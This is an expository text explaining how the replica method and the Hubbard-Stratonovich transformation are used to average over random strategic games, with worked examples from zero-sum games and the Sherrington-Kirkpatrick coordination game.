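# The replica method and the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation for averaging over random strategic games

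## Random games and what a free energy measures in them

The replica method and the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation are calculation techniques from statistical physics. The replica method grew out of work on irregular magnets, in which the forces differ from one pair of atoms to the next. Physicists have since applied both techniques to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide. They use them on games with very many strategies and no visible pattern in the payoffs. Inspecting one such game reveals little, but if the payoffs are drawn at random, physicists can calculate properties that nearly all games drawn that way share, such as how much a player can secure or how many equilibria there are.

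The calculations require averaging the logarithm of a very large sum over all possible draws of the random game. This average is hard to take directly, so the replica method replaces the logarithm with powers of the sum. Averaging those powers leaves squared terms, which the Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation then separates. This section explains what the sum is, why its logarithm matters and how both relate to people playing a game.

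### Strategies, equilibria and the value of a game

A game consists of players, a list of pure strategies for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. With two players the payoffs fit in a table, called a payoff matrix. Here is a small one:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose first that each entry is the amount the column player pays the row player. One player's gain is then the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. If the row player always plays the same row, she can be sure only of −1, because the column player may choose the column where that row's entry is −1. She does better by randomising. If she plays row 1 with probability $p$, she expects $3p-1$ against column 1 and $1-2p$ against column 2. Both equal 1/5 at $p=2/5$, and any other $p$ lowers one of them, so 1/5 is the most she can guarantee. By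 the same arithmetic, the column player can keep the expected payment to at most 1/5 by choosing column 1 with probability 2/5.

A probability distribution over pure strategies is a mixed strategy, and the pure strategies to which it gives positive probability are its support. The amount at which the two guarantees meet is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that they meet in every finite zero-sum game. For a matrix with entries $M_{ij}$, where $i$ is the choice of the player who wants a small payoff and $j$ that of the player who wants a large one, Cosson and Massoulié (2026), in *The value of random zero-sum games*, set the result beside what pure strategies achieve:

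$$\max_j \min_i M_{ij} \;\le\; v(M) \;\le\; \min_i \max_j M_{ij}.$$

In the example the three numbers are −1, 1/5 and 1. When the outer two coincide, the matrix has a saddle point in pure strategies and neither player needs to randomise. If all entries are independent draws from one continuous distribution, an $n$ by $m$ matrix has such a saddle point with probability $n!\,m!/(n+m-1)!$, which is 2/3 for a 2 by 2 game and about 1 in 9,200 for a 10 by 10 game. Large random games therefore usually require mixed strategies.

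If both players instead receive the entry in the same table, their interests coincide, and the useful notion is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Row 1 with column 1 is an equilibrium that gives each player 2. Row 2 with column 2 gives each player only 1, but it is also an equilibrium because a player who deviates alone gets −1. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses the first strategy with probability 2/5 and has an expected payoff of 1/5. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, but the definition gives no way to choose among several. Berg, in *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, treats this as the serious weakness of the concept, because most games have many equilibria with different payoffs.

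Finding all the equilibria of a game is laborious. At an equilibrium, every pure strategy in a player's support earns the same expected payoff, and no strategy outside it earns more. For given supports, one can solve a set of linear equations and check whether the solution is an equilibrium. But if each of two players has $N$ pure strategies, there are about $4^N$ combinations of supports to check, or roughly $10^{30}$ when $N$ is 50.

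### Drawing the payoffs at random

Much of classical game theory either proves general statements, such as the existence of an equilibrium, or analyzes games with a few strategies and simple payoffs. In *Matrix Games, Mixed Strategies, and Statistical Mechanics*, Berg and Engel proposed to study games with many strategies and a complicated relation between choices and payoffs by modeling that relation as a random function. Ichikawa (2026) adds in *Thermal Min-Max Games* that a random ensemble shows what is typical, whereas worst-case results, such as bounds on how hard an equilibrium is to compute, may rest on carefully built examples that hardly resemble games found in practice.

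The random payoffs are the disorder of the model. The modeller draws the payoff matrix at random once, after which it stays fixed and the players know it. A few parameters describe the ensemble. In a zero-sum game the main one is γ, the minimiser's number of strategies divided by the maximiser's. In a general two-player game it is κ, the correlation between the two players' payoffs for the same pair of choices. The game is zero-sum at κ = −1, the players' payoffs are uncorrelated at κ = 0, and the players always receive the same amount at κ = 1. The two readings of the small table above give one game with κ = −1 and one with κ = 1.

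The theory deals with the large-game limit, in which the number of strategies or players goes to infinity while ratios such as γ stay fixed. The payoffs have to be rescaled as the game grows, because otherwise the value of a game like the following tends to zero. Take an $N$ by $N$ zero-sum game whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. If a player spreads her probability evenly over all $N$ strategies, her expected payoff against each reply is an average of $N$ entries, with standard deviation $1/\sqrt N$. Her opponent picks the reply with the lowest average, which is about $\sqrt{2\log N/N}$ below zero. By the same argument, the opponent can limit her expected payoff to about $\sqrt{2\log N/N}$ above zero. The value lies between these two bounds, which both tend to zero as $N$ grows.

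Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant does not change which strategies are good, so the modeller can choose the units. Berg and Engel give the payoffs variance $1/N$ and let a player's probabilities add up to $N$ instead of 1, so a typical probability is of order one. The expected payoff against a given reply is then a sum of $N$ terms of size about $1/\sqrt N$ with mixed signs, which is also of order one. The value in these units is $\sqrt N$ times the value for payoffs of variance one and probabilities that add up to 1.

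A quantity is self-averaging if, in the limit, it takes nearly the same value in almost every large random game. The average over games describes a particular game only if the quantity has this property. Physicists usually assume self-averaging, as Berg and Engel do. Cosson and Massoulié proved it for the value of a square Gaussian game. They showed that with payoffs of variance 1 the standard deviation of the value is of order $1/N$, confirming a conjecture that Faris and Maier had made from computer experiments in the 1980s. The standard deviation cannot be of smaller order, because the average of all $N^2$ entries has standard deviation $1/N$ and adds directly to the value. In the rescaled units the standard deviation is of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the mean is zero because the two players are in symmetric positions, so almost every large square game has a rescaled value close to zero.

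Games with many players also need rescaling. Suppose that each of $N$ players chooses between −1 and +1 and wants to agree with everyone else. If each partner counted with a fixed weight $J$, the total social influence would grow with $N$ and outweigh any private preference. Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, divide $J$ by the number of partners so that the balance between private and social motives does not depend on population size. When the weights have random signs, their effects partly cancel, so weights of order $1/\sqrt N$ are small enough to keep the total influence from growing with $N$.

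### The partition function

Let $s$ stand for a complete list of choices, one for each player, and let $H(s)$ be some criterion by which to judge it, with larger values better. The partition function adds up all the lists, each with a weight that grows with its merit:

$$Z=\sum_s e^{\beta H(s)} .$$

The inverse temperature β sets how much more weight better choices get. At β = 0, all choices count equally. The free energy is $F=-\frac1\beta\log Z$. The minus sign comes from physics, where systems tend towards low energy, so $-H$ serves as the energy.

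A simple bound explains the interest in this quantity. The sum is at least as large as its largest term, and at most as large as that term times the number of terms. Hence

$$\max_s H(s)\;\le\;-F\;\le\;\max_s H(s)+\frac{\log(\text{number of lists})}{\beta}.$$

As β grows, the right-hand correction vanishes and $-F$ approaches the best attainable value of the criterion. In the small game with common payoffs, if $H$ is the table entry, then $Z=e^{2\beta}+e^{\beta}+2e^{-\beta}$, and $-F$ falls from 2.38 at β = 1 to 2.02 at β = 3, approaching the maximum of 2.

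At intermediate β the free energy mixes quality with quantity. If one picks a list with probability $P(s)=e^{\beta H(s)}/Z$, called the Boltzmann distribution (or Gibbs distribution), then

$$-F=\langle H\rangle+\frac1\beta\Big(-\sum_s P(s)\log P(s)\Big),$$

where $\langle H\rangle$ is the average merit of the lists so picked and the bracket is their entropy, a logarithmic measure of how many lists share the probability. A large game has exponentially many lists, so its entropy is proportional to $N$. This is another reason for the scaling of payoffs. Unless $H$ is also proportional to $N$, one of the two terms drowns the other and the limit is trivial.

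Researchers have used $Z$ to measure three things in random games. For zero-sum games, Berg and Engel defined it as the fraction of a player's mixed strategies that guarantee a payoff of at least ν. For general two-player games, Berg defined it as the number of Nash equilibria at which the players earn given payoffs. In models of noisy choice, it is a sum of Boltzmann weights over the choices, as in the formula above.

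The small table can illustrate the zero-sum version as well. The row player secures ν if $3p-1\ge\nu$ and $1-2p\ge\nu$, so $p$ must lie between $(1+\nu)/3$ and $(1-\nu)/2$. The length of that interval is

$$Z(\nu)=\frac{1-5\nu}{6}\qquad\text{for }-1\le\nu\le\tfrac15 .$$

Every strategy guarantees a payoff of −1, a sixth of them guarantee 0, and the fraction falls to zero at the value of the game, 1/5. So one can find the value without solving for the optimal strategy, by finding the payoff at which the volume of strategies that guarantee it reaches zero. Neither this calculation nor the counting of equilibria involves β. In both cases authors call $\frac1N\log Z$ an entropy, though they calculate it in the same way as a free energy.

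### Why the average is of the logarithm

It would be much easier to average $Z$ itself over the random games. An invented case shows what can go wrong. Imagine games of size $N$ that have exactly one equilibrium, except that with probability $e^{-N}$ a game has $e^{3N}$ of them. The mean number is

$$(1-e^{-N})\cdot 1+e^{-N}e^{3N}\approx e^{2N}.$$

For $N=10$, the mean number of equilibria is about 485 million, although more than 99.99 per cent of the games have only one. The mean is correct, but it does not describe a game that anyone is likely to see. The logarithm of the number of equilibria is 0 in an ordinary game and $3N$ in a rare one, so its mean is $3Ne^{-N}$, which is close to 0. The exponential of that mean is therefore close to 1, the number of equilibria in a typical game.

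Low powers of the number of equilibria are also less sensitive to the rare games. The mean of the $n$-th power is about $1+e^{(3n-1)N}$, so the rare games dominate it when $n$ is above 1/3 and the ordinary games dominate it when $n$ is below 1/3. This is why the replica method, which recovers the average of a logarithm from averages of $Z^n$, has to let $n$ go to zero.

The average of $\log Z$ is the quenched average, and the logarithm of the average of $Z$ is the annealed average. Baldwin and Swingle (2023), in *Revisiting the replica trick*, explain that physicists want the quenched average for disordered systems because it holds the random numbers fixed while the system settles and averages over them only afterwards, so its derivatives give the averages of measurable quantities. Games follow the same order, since the payoffs are fixed before people play. Because the logarithm is concave,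 Jensen's inequality puts the quenched average at or below the annealed one, so the annealed average is an easily computed upper bound even where it is a bad estimate.

How bad it can get is visible in a model that physicists know as the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model and that one can read as a game. Each of $N$ players chooses $s_i=\pm1$. For every pair, chance draws a Gaussian number $J_{ij}$ with mean 0 and variance $1/N$, and both members of the pair receive $J_{ij}s_is_j$. Some pairs do well to agree and others to differ, and a player cannot usually satisfy all her partners. Take as criterion the total over pairs, $H=\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j$. For any fixed list of choices $H$ is a sum of $N(N-1)/2$ independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian with variance $(N-1)/2$, and the average of $e^{\beta H}$ is $e^{\beta^2(N-1)/4}$. There are $2^N$ lists. Divided by $\beta N$, the logarithm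 of the average of $Z$ therefore tends to

$$\frac{\log 2}{\beta}+\frac{\beta}{4}.$$

The annealed quantity falls until β is about 1.67, where it equals 0.83, and then rises without limit. The quenched quantity does not rise, because for any single game $\frac1\beta\log Z$ never increases with β and approaches the best attainable $H$. Since the quenched average is also at most the annealed one, it stays at or below 0.83 for every larger β. At low temperature, the annealed calculation therefore gives a total higher than any choices could produce in a typical game. The excess comes from rare draws with unusually favourable numbers.

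### When the Boltzmann weight describes play

So far β has been a mathematical parameter, but in some games it also describes behaviour. Suppose players follow the logit rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the player's payoff from that action given what the others are doing. A player with a large β usually picks the best reply, and one with β = 0 picks uniformly at random. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction*, studied populations in which players revise their choices in ways like this. Konno and Ioannides (2018), in *Exact Solution of Spatial and Network Logit Games*, credit him with recognising that Gibbs distributions have a logit interpretation.

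In the version Blume and Durlauf present, each player has an alarm clock that rings at random moments, independently of the others. When it rings, she looks at the other players' current choices and makes a new choice by the logit rule, without looking ahead. The question is how often, in the long run, the population is in each state.

The answer is simple if the game has a potential function. This is a function $H$ of all players' choices that, when one player deviates alone, changes by the same amount as her payoff. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley introduced the general class of potential games in 1996. If all players receive the same payoff, that payoff is a potential. The random game with the numbers $J_{ij}$ also has a potential, the total over pairs, because a player who switches alters only the terms in which she appears, and their sum changes by the same amount as her payoff.

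Consider two states that differ only in the action of player $i$, who plays $a$ in one and $b$ in the other. Under the logit rule, she chooses $a$ and $b$ with probabilities in the ratio $e^{\beta(u_i(a)-u_i(b))}$. In a potential game, this payoff difference equals $H(a)-H(b)$, the difference in potential between the two states. If each state has probability $P(s)=e^{\beta H(s)}/Z$, the probabilities of the two states are in the same ratio, so moves from $b$ to $a$ occur as often as moves from $a$ to $b$. This balance holds for every pair of neighbouring states, so the distribution is stationary. The Boltzmann distribution therefore describes long-run play, with $\beta$ as the players' precision. As $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the states with the highest potential. The revision process gives a reason for Monderer and Shapley's suggestion that the maximum of the potential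 might deserve a privileged place among the equilibria.

The argument depends on the potential, which allows little variety among players. Suppose player $i$ has precision $\beta_i$ and gives weight $J_{ij}$ to agreeing with player $j$. Blume and Durlauf find that a joint distribution of this form exists only if $\beta_iJ_{ij}=\beta_jJ_{ji}$ for every pair. Games that fail such conditions need other methods.

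*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) adds logit noise to a game in a different way. Each player randomises according to expected payoffs, assuming that the others do too. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of this process, where each player's choice probabilities are a noisy response to the others' actual probabilities. The players randomise independently, whereas in the Boltzmann distribution their choices are correlated because each player has been reacting to the others' observed choices.

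The common-payoff table shows how much this matters. In a quantal response equilibrium both players choose their first strategy with the same probability $p$, which must satisfy

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(5p-2)}} .$$

At β = 1 the only solution is $p\approx0.936$. The probabilities of the outcomes are then as follows.

| Outcome at β = 1 | Boltzmann distribution | Quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
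| Both play their first strategy (payoff 2) | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Both play their second strategy (payoff 1) | 0.25 | 0.004 |
| They fail to match (payoff −1) | 0.07 | 0.12 |

Players who watch each other spend a quarter of their time at the poorer equilibrium, because neither wants to be the only one to leave, while players who randomise independently almost never land there together. At β = 3, the equation for $p$ now has three solutions, one near each Nash equilibrium of the game, but the Boltzmann distribution is still unique and puts 95 per cent of its weight on the best outcome. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the noise vanishes, and that in generic games this process selects a unique Nash equilibrium. The selected equilibrium need not maximise a potential, and most games do not have one.

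In large populations, quantal response equilibrium and the Boltzmann distribution are easy to confuse because they can lead to the same equation. Suppose that all $N$ players want to conform, with weight $J/N$ per partner, and have a private bias $h$ towards +1. The average choice $m$ in a quantal response equilibrium satisfies $m=\tanh\beta(h+Jm)$, which is also the textbook equation for a simple magnet. Leonidov, Savvateev and Semenov (2021), in *Ising Game on Graphs*, find this rather surprising, since a game equilibrium arises from consistent individual choices, while a magnet's equilibrium minimizes a free energy. When $h=0$ and $\beta J>1$, the equation has three solutions, $m=0$ and two opposite values, and all three are quantal response equilibria. Under the Boltzmann distribution, however, the configurations with $m=0$, in which the population is evenly divided, are the least likely.

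Blume and Durlauf show that over any fixed stretch of time, the average choice $m$ in a large population follows the equation $\dot m=\tanh\beta(h+Jm)-m$. For a small bias $h$ and large β, it can settle near either of two stable values. The majority on the side of $h$, which the Boltzmann distribution predicts, wins out only in the very long run, so a population observed for a year might well be near the other stable value.

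Finally, in some models β is only a device for finding a minimum or maximum, and no player makes logit errors. The analyst computes the free energy at finite β, then lets β go to infinity to obtain the optimum. In zero-sum games, β can be interpreted either way. These games generally have no potential, so Blume's revision process does not lead to a Boltzmann distribution. Ichikawa instead builds one by giving each side its own inverse temperature. The minimiser draws a mixed strategy at random, favouring good ones, and the maximiser sees it and draws a noisy reply. At finite temperatures this is a model of imperfect players. If the maximiser's β goes to infinity first and the minimiser's afterwards, the free energy becomes the ordinary value of the game.

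## Averaging a random coordination game with replicas and a Gaussian identity

The Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game, in which every pair of players shares a random payoff, is a convenient one to work through, because its average is short and uses most of the devices that harder games need. Its potential is

$$H(s)=\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j ,$$

where each $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the $J_{ij}$ are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/N$. The aim is to find the average of $\log Z$ over the payoffs.

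Garnier-Brun, Benzaquen and Bouchaud (2024), in *Unlearnable Games and "Satisficing" Decisions*, call a version of this model the SK-game, after the physicists David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick. They interpret a positive $J_{ij}$ as a link between a supplier and a client, and a negative one as competition between two firms for the same customers. The model also describes people who each choose one of two rooms and get along with only some of the others. Player $i$ earns $s_ih_i$, where the incentive $h_i=\sum_jJ_{ij}s_j$ is all she needs to know about the others. They also let $J_{ij}$ differ from $J_{ji}$, which removes the potential, but here the two are equal.

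### Replacing the logarithm by powers

Any positive number $Z$ satisfies $Z^n=e^{n\log Z}=1+n\log Z+\dots$, where the omitted terms are of order $n^2$. Averaging, subtracting 1 and dividing by $n$ gives the replica identity,

$$\mathbb E[\log Z]=\lim_{n\to0}\frac{\mathbb E[Z^n]-1}{n}=\lim_{n\to0}\frac1n\log\mathbb E[Z^n].$$

For example, if $Z$ is 1 in half of all games and 100 in the other half, the mean of $\log Z$ is $\log 10$, or 2.30. The two expressions approach this value as follows.

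| $n$ | $(\mathbb E[Z^n]-1)/n$ | $\frac1n\log\mathbb E[Z^n]$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 3.92 |
| 0.1 | 2.92 | 2.57 |
| 0.01 | 2.36 | 2.33 |

In *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*, Charbonneau (2022) finds the identity in a letter from the mathematician Frigyes Riesz to G. H. Hardy, who was collecting inequalities at the end of the 1920s. Physicists rediscovered it around 1970, apparently without knowing of Riesz. One of them, Sam Edwards, wanted a theory of rubber. The links between rubber molecules are random but stay fixed in any one piece, much as the payoffs stay fixed in any one game. Edwards and Philip Anderson then applied the identity to irregular magnets, and Sherrington and Kirkpatrick used it in 1975 on the model treated here.

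According to *A Friendly Tutorial on Mean-Field Spin Glass Techniques for Non-Physicists* (2022), the identity is exact under mild conditions for a fixed number of players. The steps that follow are doubtful. In a real model nobody can average $Z^{0.1}$ directly, so the analyst averages $Z^n$ for $n=1,2,3,\dots$, keeps only the leading exponential growth in $N$, looks for a formula that also makes sense for non-integer $n$, and lets $n$ go to zero in it.

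### Copies of one game

For a whole number $n$, the power $Z^n$ is a sum over $n$ separate lists of choices,

$$Z^n=\sum_{s^1}\cdots\sum_{s^n}\exp\Big(\beta\sum_{a=1}^nH(s^a)\Big).$$

The superscript labels the $n$ replicas, which are copies of the same population of $N$ people, all playing with the same payoffs $J_{ij}$. As long as the payoffs are fixed, the choices in one replica do not affect those in another.

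Averaging over the payoffs changes this. The number $J_{ij}$ appears once in every copy, multiplied in total by $t=\beta\sum_as_i^as_j^a$, and a Gaussian number with variance $1/N$ satisfies $\mathbb E[e^{tJ}]=e^{t^2/2N}$. Hence

$$\mathbb E[Z^n]=\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n}\exp\Big\{\frac{\beta^2}{2N}\sum_{i<j}\Big(\sum_as_i^as_j^a\Big)^2\Big\}.$$

The square is a double sum over copies $a$ and $b$, with terms $s_i^as_i^b\,s_j^as_j^b$. Define the overlap of two copies as

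$$q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_is_i^as_i^b ,$$

which is the fraction of players who choose alike in both copies minus the fraction who choose differently. The product $s_i^as_i^b$ is always $\pm1$, so summing over pairs of players gives $\sum_{i<j}s_i^as_i^bs_j^as_j^b=\frac12(N^2q_{ab}^2-N)$. In the $n$ terms with $a=b$ the overlap is 1, and every other pair of copies occurs twice. Collecting everything,

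$$\mathbb E[Z^n]=e^{\beta^2(Nn-n^2)/4}\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n}\exp\Big(\frac{N\beta^2}{2}\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}^2\Big).$$

Morone, Caltagirone and colleagues (2014) reach the same expression in *Replica Theory and Spin Glasses*, notes from lectures by Giorgio Parisi. When $n=1$ there are no pairs of copies, and the expression reduces to the mean of $Z$ found earlier, $2^Ne^{\beta^2(N-1)/4}$.

The formula no longer contains the payoffs. Instead, it gives extra weight to copies that resemble each other or are mirror images. The copies are linked through inference, although no player in one copy reacts to anyone in another. If an observer who does not know the payoffs sees players 1 and 2 agree in one copy, the observer can infer that $J_{12}$ is more likely to be positive, and so that the two players are more likely to agree in the next copy too.

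### Decoupling the players

The sum is still hard, because $q_{ab}^2$ multiplies every player's choices by every other player's. The Hubbard-Stratonovich transformation removes such a square. For any positive $c$,

$$e^{cy^2/2}=\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi c}}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-x^2/2c\,+\,xy}\,dx .$$

To prove it, complete the square in the exponent:

$$-\frac{x^2}{2c}+xy=-\frac{(x-cy)^2}{2c}+\frac{cy^2}{2}.$$

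The last term does not depend on $x$, so it comes out of the integral. The remaining integrand is a Gaussian curve centred at $cy$, and its area is $\sqrt{2\pi c}$ regardless of its centre. The identity replaces the $y^2$ in the exponent with a term linear in $y$, but adds an integral over $x$. For $c=1$, it can be written as $e^{y^2/2}=\mathbb E_z[e^{yz}]$, where $z$ is a standard Gaussian random variable.

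Now apply it to each pair of copies, with $y=\sum_is_i^as_i^b$, $c=\beta^2/N$ and $x=\beta^2Q_{ab}$:

$$e^{N\beta^2q_{ab}^2/2}=\beta\sqrt{\frac N{2\pi}}\int dQ_{ab}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{N\beta^2}2Q_{ab}^2+\beta^2Q_{ab}\sum_is_i^as_i^b\Big).$$

The exponent is a plain sum over players. With the numbers $Q_{ab}$ held fixed, the sum over all $2^{Nn}$ combinations of choices is therefore the $N$-th power of a sum for one player,

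$$Z_1(Q)=\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n=\pm1}\exp\Big(\beta^2\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}s^as^b\Big),$$

which has only $2^n$ terms. Apart from factors that do not grow exponentially with $N$,

$$\mathbb E[Z^n]\simeq\int\prod_{a<b}dQ_{ab}\;\exp\Big\{N\Big[\frac{n\beta^2}4-\frac{\beta^2}2\sum_{a<b}Q_{ab}^2+\log Z_1(Q)\Big]\Big\}.$$

For each player, $Q_{ab}$ is the strength of the tie between her own choices in copies $a$ and $b$. The other $N-1$ players now affect her only through how similar the two populations are as a whole. Completing the square shows that, for given choices, $Q_{ab}$ is Gaussian with mean equal to the overlap $q_{ab}$ and variance $1/(\beta^2N)$, which vanishes as the population grows.

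Because the exponent is proportional to $N$, a small neighbourhood of one matrix $Q$ supplies nearly the whole integral when $N$ is large. This is the saddle point. Setting the derivative with respect to $Q_{ab}$ to zero gives

$$Q_{ab}=\langle s^as^b\rangle_1 ,$$

where the brackets denote the average under the weights in $Z_1(Q)$. The tie assumed between two copies of a player has to equal the agreement that it produces. The condition resembles the equation $m=\tanh\beta(h+Jm)$ for players who all want to conform, with agreement between copies in place of agreement between people.

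The overlap also has a meaning within a single game. Let $m_i$ be player $i$'s long-run average choice for given payoffs. Two copies share the payoffs but are otherwise independent, so the mean of $s_i^as_i^b$ is $m_i^2$, and the mean overlap is $\frac1N\sum_im_i^2$. This is near 1 when nearly every player keeps to one choice, though some keep to +1 and others to −1, and it is 0 when every player makes both choices equally often. Reversing every choice leaves $H$ unchanged, so strictly speaking each $m_i$ is zero. To avoid this, physicists add a slight common bias towards +1, take the large-game limit, and only then remove the bias.

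### What is left for a single player

The one-player sum $Z_1(Q)$ still ties the copies together. If all the overlaps have one common positive value $q$, which is the assumption of replica symmetry, then

$$\sum_{a<b}s^as^b=\tfrac12\Big[\Big(\sum_as^a\Big)^2-n\Big],$$

and the same identity applies again, this time to a sum over copies:

$$e^{\beta^2q(\sum_as^a)^2/2}=\mathbb E_z\Big[e^{\beta\sqrt q\,z\sum_as^a}\Big].$$

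Given $z$, the copies are independent, and in each one the player faces a fixed incentive $\sqrt q\,z$ towards +1. So $z$ represents her position in the network of payoffs. It differs between players but is the same in every copy, because the copies share the same payoffs. Young (2017), in *Notes on the replica symmetric solution of the classical and quantum SK*, uses the identity twice in this way, first for the players and then for the copies. Finding $q$ is a separate problem, which depends on whether the overlaps are all equal.

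A simpler game shows that the incentive can be taken literally. Charbonneau (2017), in *Lecture Notes on the Statistical Mechanics of Disordered Systems*, solves a model of a magnet that can be read as a population in which everyone wants to conform and each player also has a private random taste $h_i$ for +1. The criterion is $\frac1N(\sum_is_i)^2+\sum_ih_is_i$. Here too there are two squares. The first comes from the wish to conform, and its field settles at the population's average choice $m$, which adds $2m$ to every player's incentive. The second appears when Charbonneau averages over the tastes, and its field, multiplied by their standard deviation, is the taste $h_i$. Averaging removes the taste from the formula, and the Gaussian identity restores it as a variable to integrate over at the end. Players in the coordination game have no private tastes, but the random payoffs have much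 the same effect.

### Two copies in full

With $n=2$ there is one overlap, and every step is explicit. Write $s$ and $s'$ for the two lists. Then

$$\mathbb E[Z^2]=e^{\beta^2(N-2)/2}\sum_{s,s'}e^{N\beta^2q^2/2},\qquad q=\frac1N\sum_is_is_i' .$$

We can check the formula with two players. In this case, $Z=4\cosh\beta J_{12}$ and $J_{12}$ has variance 1/2, so a direct calculation gives $\mathbb E[Z^2]=8(1+e^{\beta^2})$. The formula gives the same value because 8 of the 16 combinations of choices have $q=\pm1$ and contribute $8e^{\beta^2}$ in total, while the other 8 have $q=0$ and contribute 8.

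For general $N$ the identity introduces one field $Q$, and the one-player sum is $\sum_{s,s'=\pm1}e^{\beta^2Qss'}=4\cosh\beta^2Q$. Therefore

$$\mathbb E[Z^2]=4^Ne^{\beta^2(N-2)/2}\,\beta\sqrt{\frac N{2\pi}}\int dQ\,\exp\Big\{N\Big[-\frac{\beta^2Q^2}2+\log\cosh\beta^2Q\Big]\Big\}.$$

The saddle-point condition is $Q=\tanh\beta^2Q$. If β is below 1, its only solution is $Q=0$. Near zero the bracket is approximately $-\beta^2(1-\beta^2)Q^2/2$, so the integral is an ordinary Gaussian one, and

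$$\frac{\mathbb E[Z^2]}{(\mathbb E[Z])^2}\to\frac{e^{-\beta^2/2}}{\sqrt{1-\beta^2}} .$$

At β = 0.5 the ratio is 1.02, so $Z$ varies little between games. By the Paley-Zygmund inequality, a positive random variable exceeds half its mean with probability at least a quarter of the inverse of this ratio, so at β = 0.5 at least 24 per cent of large games have $Z$ above half its mean. The quantity $\frac1N\log Z$ is also self-averaging, because changing $J_{ij}$ changes $\log Z$ at a rate of at most β, so the standard deviation of $\frac1N\log Z$ is at most $\beta/\sqrt{2N}$. Together these two results show, without taking $n\to0$, that the quenched and annealed averages agree to leading order in $N$ for every β below 1.

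Above β = 1, the maximum is no longer at $Q=0$. At β = 1.5 it is at $Q=\pm0.98$, where the bracket equals 0.44, so the mean of $Z^2$ exceeds the square of the mean of $Z$ by a factor that grows like $e^{0.44N}$. Rare games now dominate the mean of $Z^2$. The value 0.98 is the overlap in those games, not in a typical one, so the calculation cannot stop at two copies.

### When the square comes before the average

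In the coordination game, $H$ is linear in the random payoffs, so the average can come first and the identity second. In some other games, such as the minority game, the criterion is itself a square. Players in a minority game do well when the total of their actions stays near zero, and that total depends on choice rules drawn at random. Squaring the total multiplies each player's random rule by every other player's, so the average doesn't split into separate factors unless the identity is applied first.

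An invented example with the same structure has a total $A=\sum_i\varepsilon_im_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability and $m_i$ is the weight that player $i$ gives to her random rule. The task is to average $e^{-\beta A^2/2N}$. The square now has a minus sign, and the identity takes the form

$$e^{-y^2/2}=\mathbb E_z\big[e^{iyz}\big],$$

with an imaginary field. A real one could not work, because $\mathbb E_z[e^{yz}]$ is never below 1 and $e^{-y^2/2}$ is never above it. The exponent is then linear in the $\varepsilon_i$, which are independent, so the average factorises player by player:

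$$\mathbb E\big[e^{-\beta A^2/2N}\big]=\mathbb E_z\prod_i\cos\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac\beta N}\,z\,m_i\Big)\approx\mathbb E_z\Big[e^{-\beta qz^2/2}\Big]=\frac1{\sqrt{1+\beta q}},\qquad q=\frac1N\sum_im_i^2 .$$

With β = 1 and every $m_i=1$, the exact average is 0.684 for two players and 0.703 for ten, and the large-$N$ formula gives 0.707. With $n$ copies, each copy has its own field, and the result is $\det(I+\beta Q)^{-1/2}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $Q_{ab}=\frac1N\sum_im_i^am_i^b$. Overlaps therefore appear here too, even though each field belonged to a single copy.

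*Correlated Anarchy in Overlapping Wireless Networks* (Mertikopoulos and Moustakas, 2008) follows this order for wireless users who pick an access point by randomly drawn rules. *Diversity of scales makes an advantage* (Pištěk and Slanina, 2014) does the same with fields for a minority game in which some players count for more than others, like lorries among cars on a road.

These fields are harder to interpret from a player's point of view than those in the coordination game. If people gained from a large total, the field would be real and act as a common incentive to push the total one way, as the average choice does among players who want to conform. But here the field is imaginary, and nobody can respond to an imaginary incentive. The field $z$ tracks the total, and its factor $i$ penalises large totals by making their contributions cancel.

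### Fixing the overlaps directly

Many authors avoid the identity at the step that decouples the players. They treat the overlap itself as the variable of integration and impose its definition with a delta function, an idealised spike that is zero unless its argument vanishes. A delta function has a Fourier representation, which for one pair of copies reads

$$\delta\Big(Nq_{ab}-\sum_is_i^as_i^b\Big)=\int\frac{d\hat q_{ab}}{2\pi i}\,\exp\Big\{-\hat q_{ab}\Big(Nq_{ab}-\sum_is_i^as_i^b\Big)\Big\},$$

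with $\hat q_{ab}$ running along the imaginary axis. The exponent is again linear in the products $s_i^as_i^b$, so the players separate as before. Per player, it becomes

$$\frac{n\beta^2}4+\frac{\beta^2}2\sum_{a<b}q_{ab}^2-\sum_{a<b}\hat q_{ab}q_{ab}+\log\sum_{s^1,\dots,s^n=\pm1}\exp\Big(\sum_{a<b}\hat q_{ab}s^as^b\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $q_{ab}$ to zero gives $\hat q_{ab}=\beta^2q_{ab}$. Substituting this turns the second and third terms into $-\frac{\beta^2}2\sum q_{ab}^2$, so the expression matches the one from the Gaussian identity. Although $\hat q_{ab}$ runs over imaginary values, its value at the saddle point is real.

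The variable $\hat q_{ab}$ is conjugate to the overlap. It is the strength of the tie between copies that would make the overlap $q_{ab}$ typical. Two copies show this well. Out of $4^N$ pairs of lists, the fraction with overlap $q$ is roughly $e^{-NI(q)}$, where

$$I(q)=\tfrac12\big[(1+q)\log(1+q)+(1-q)\log(1-q)\big].$$

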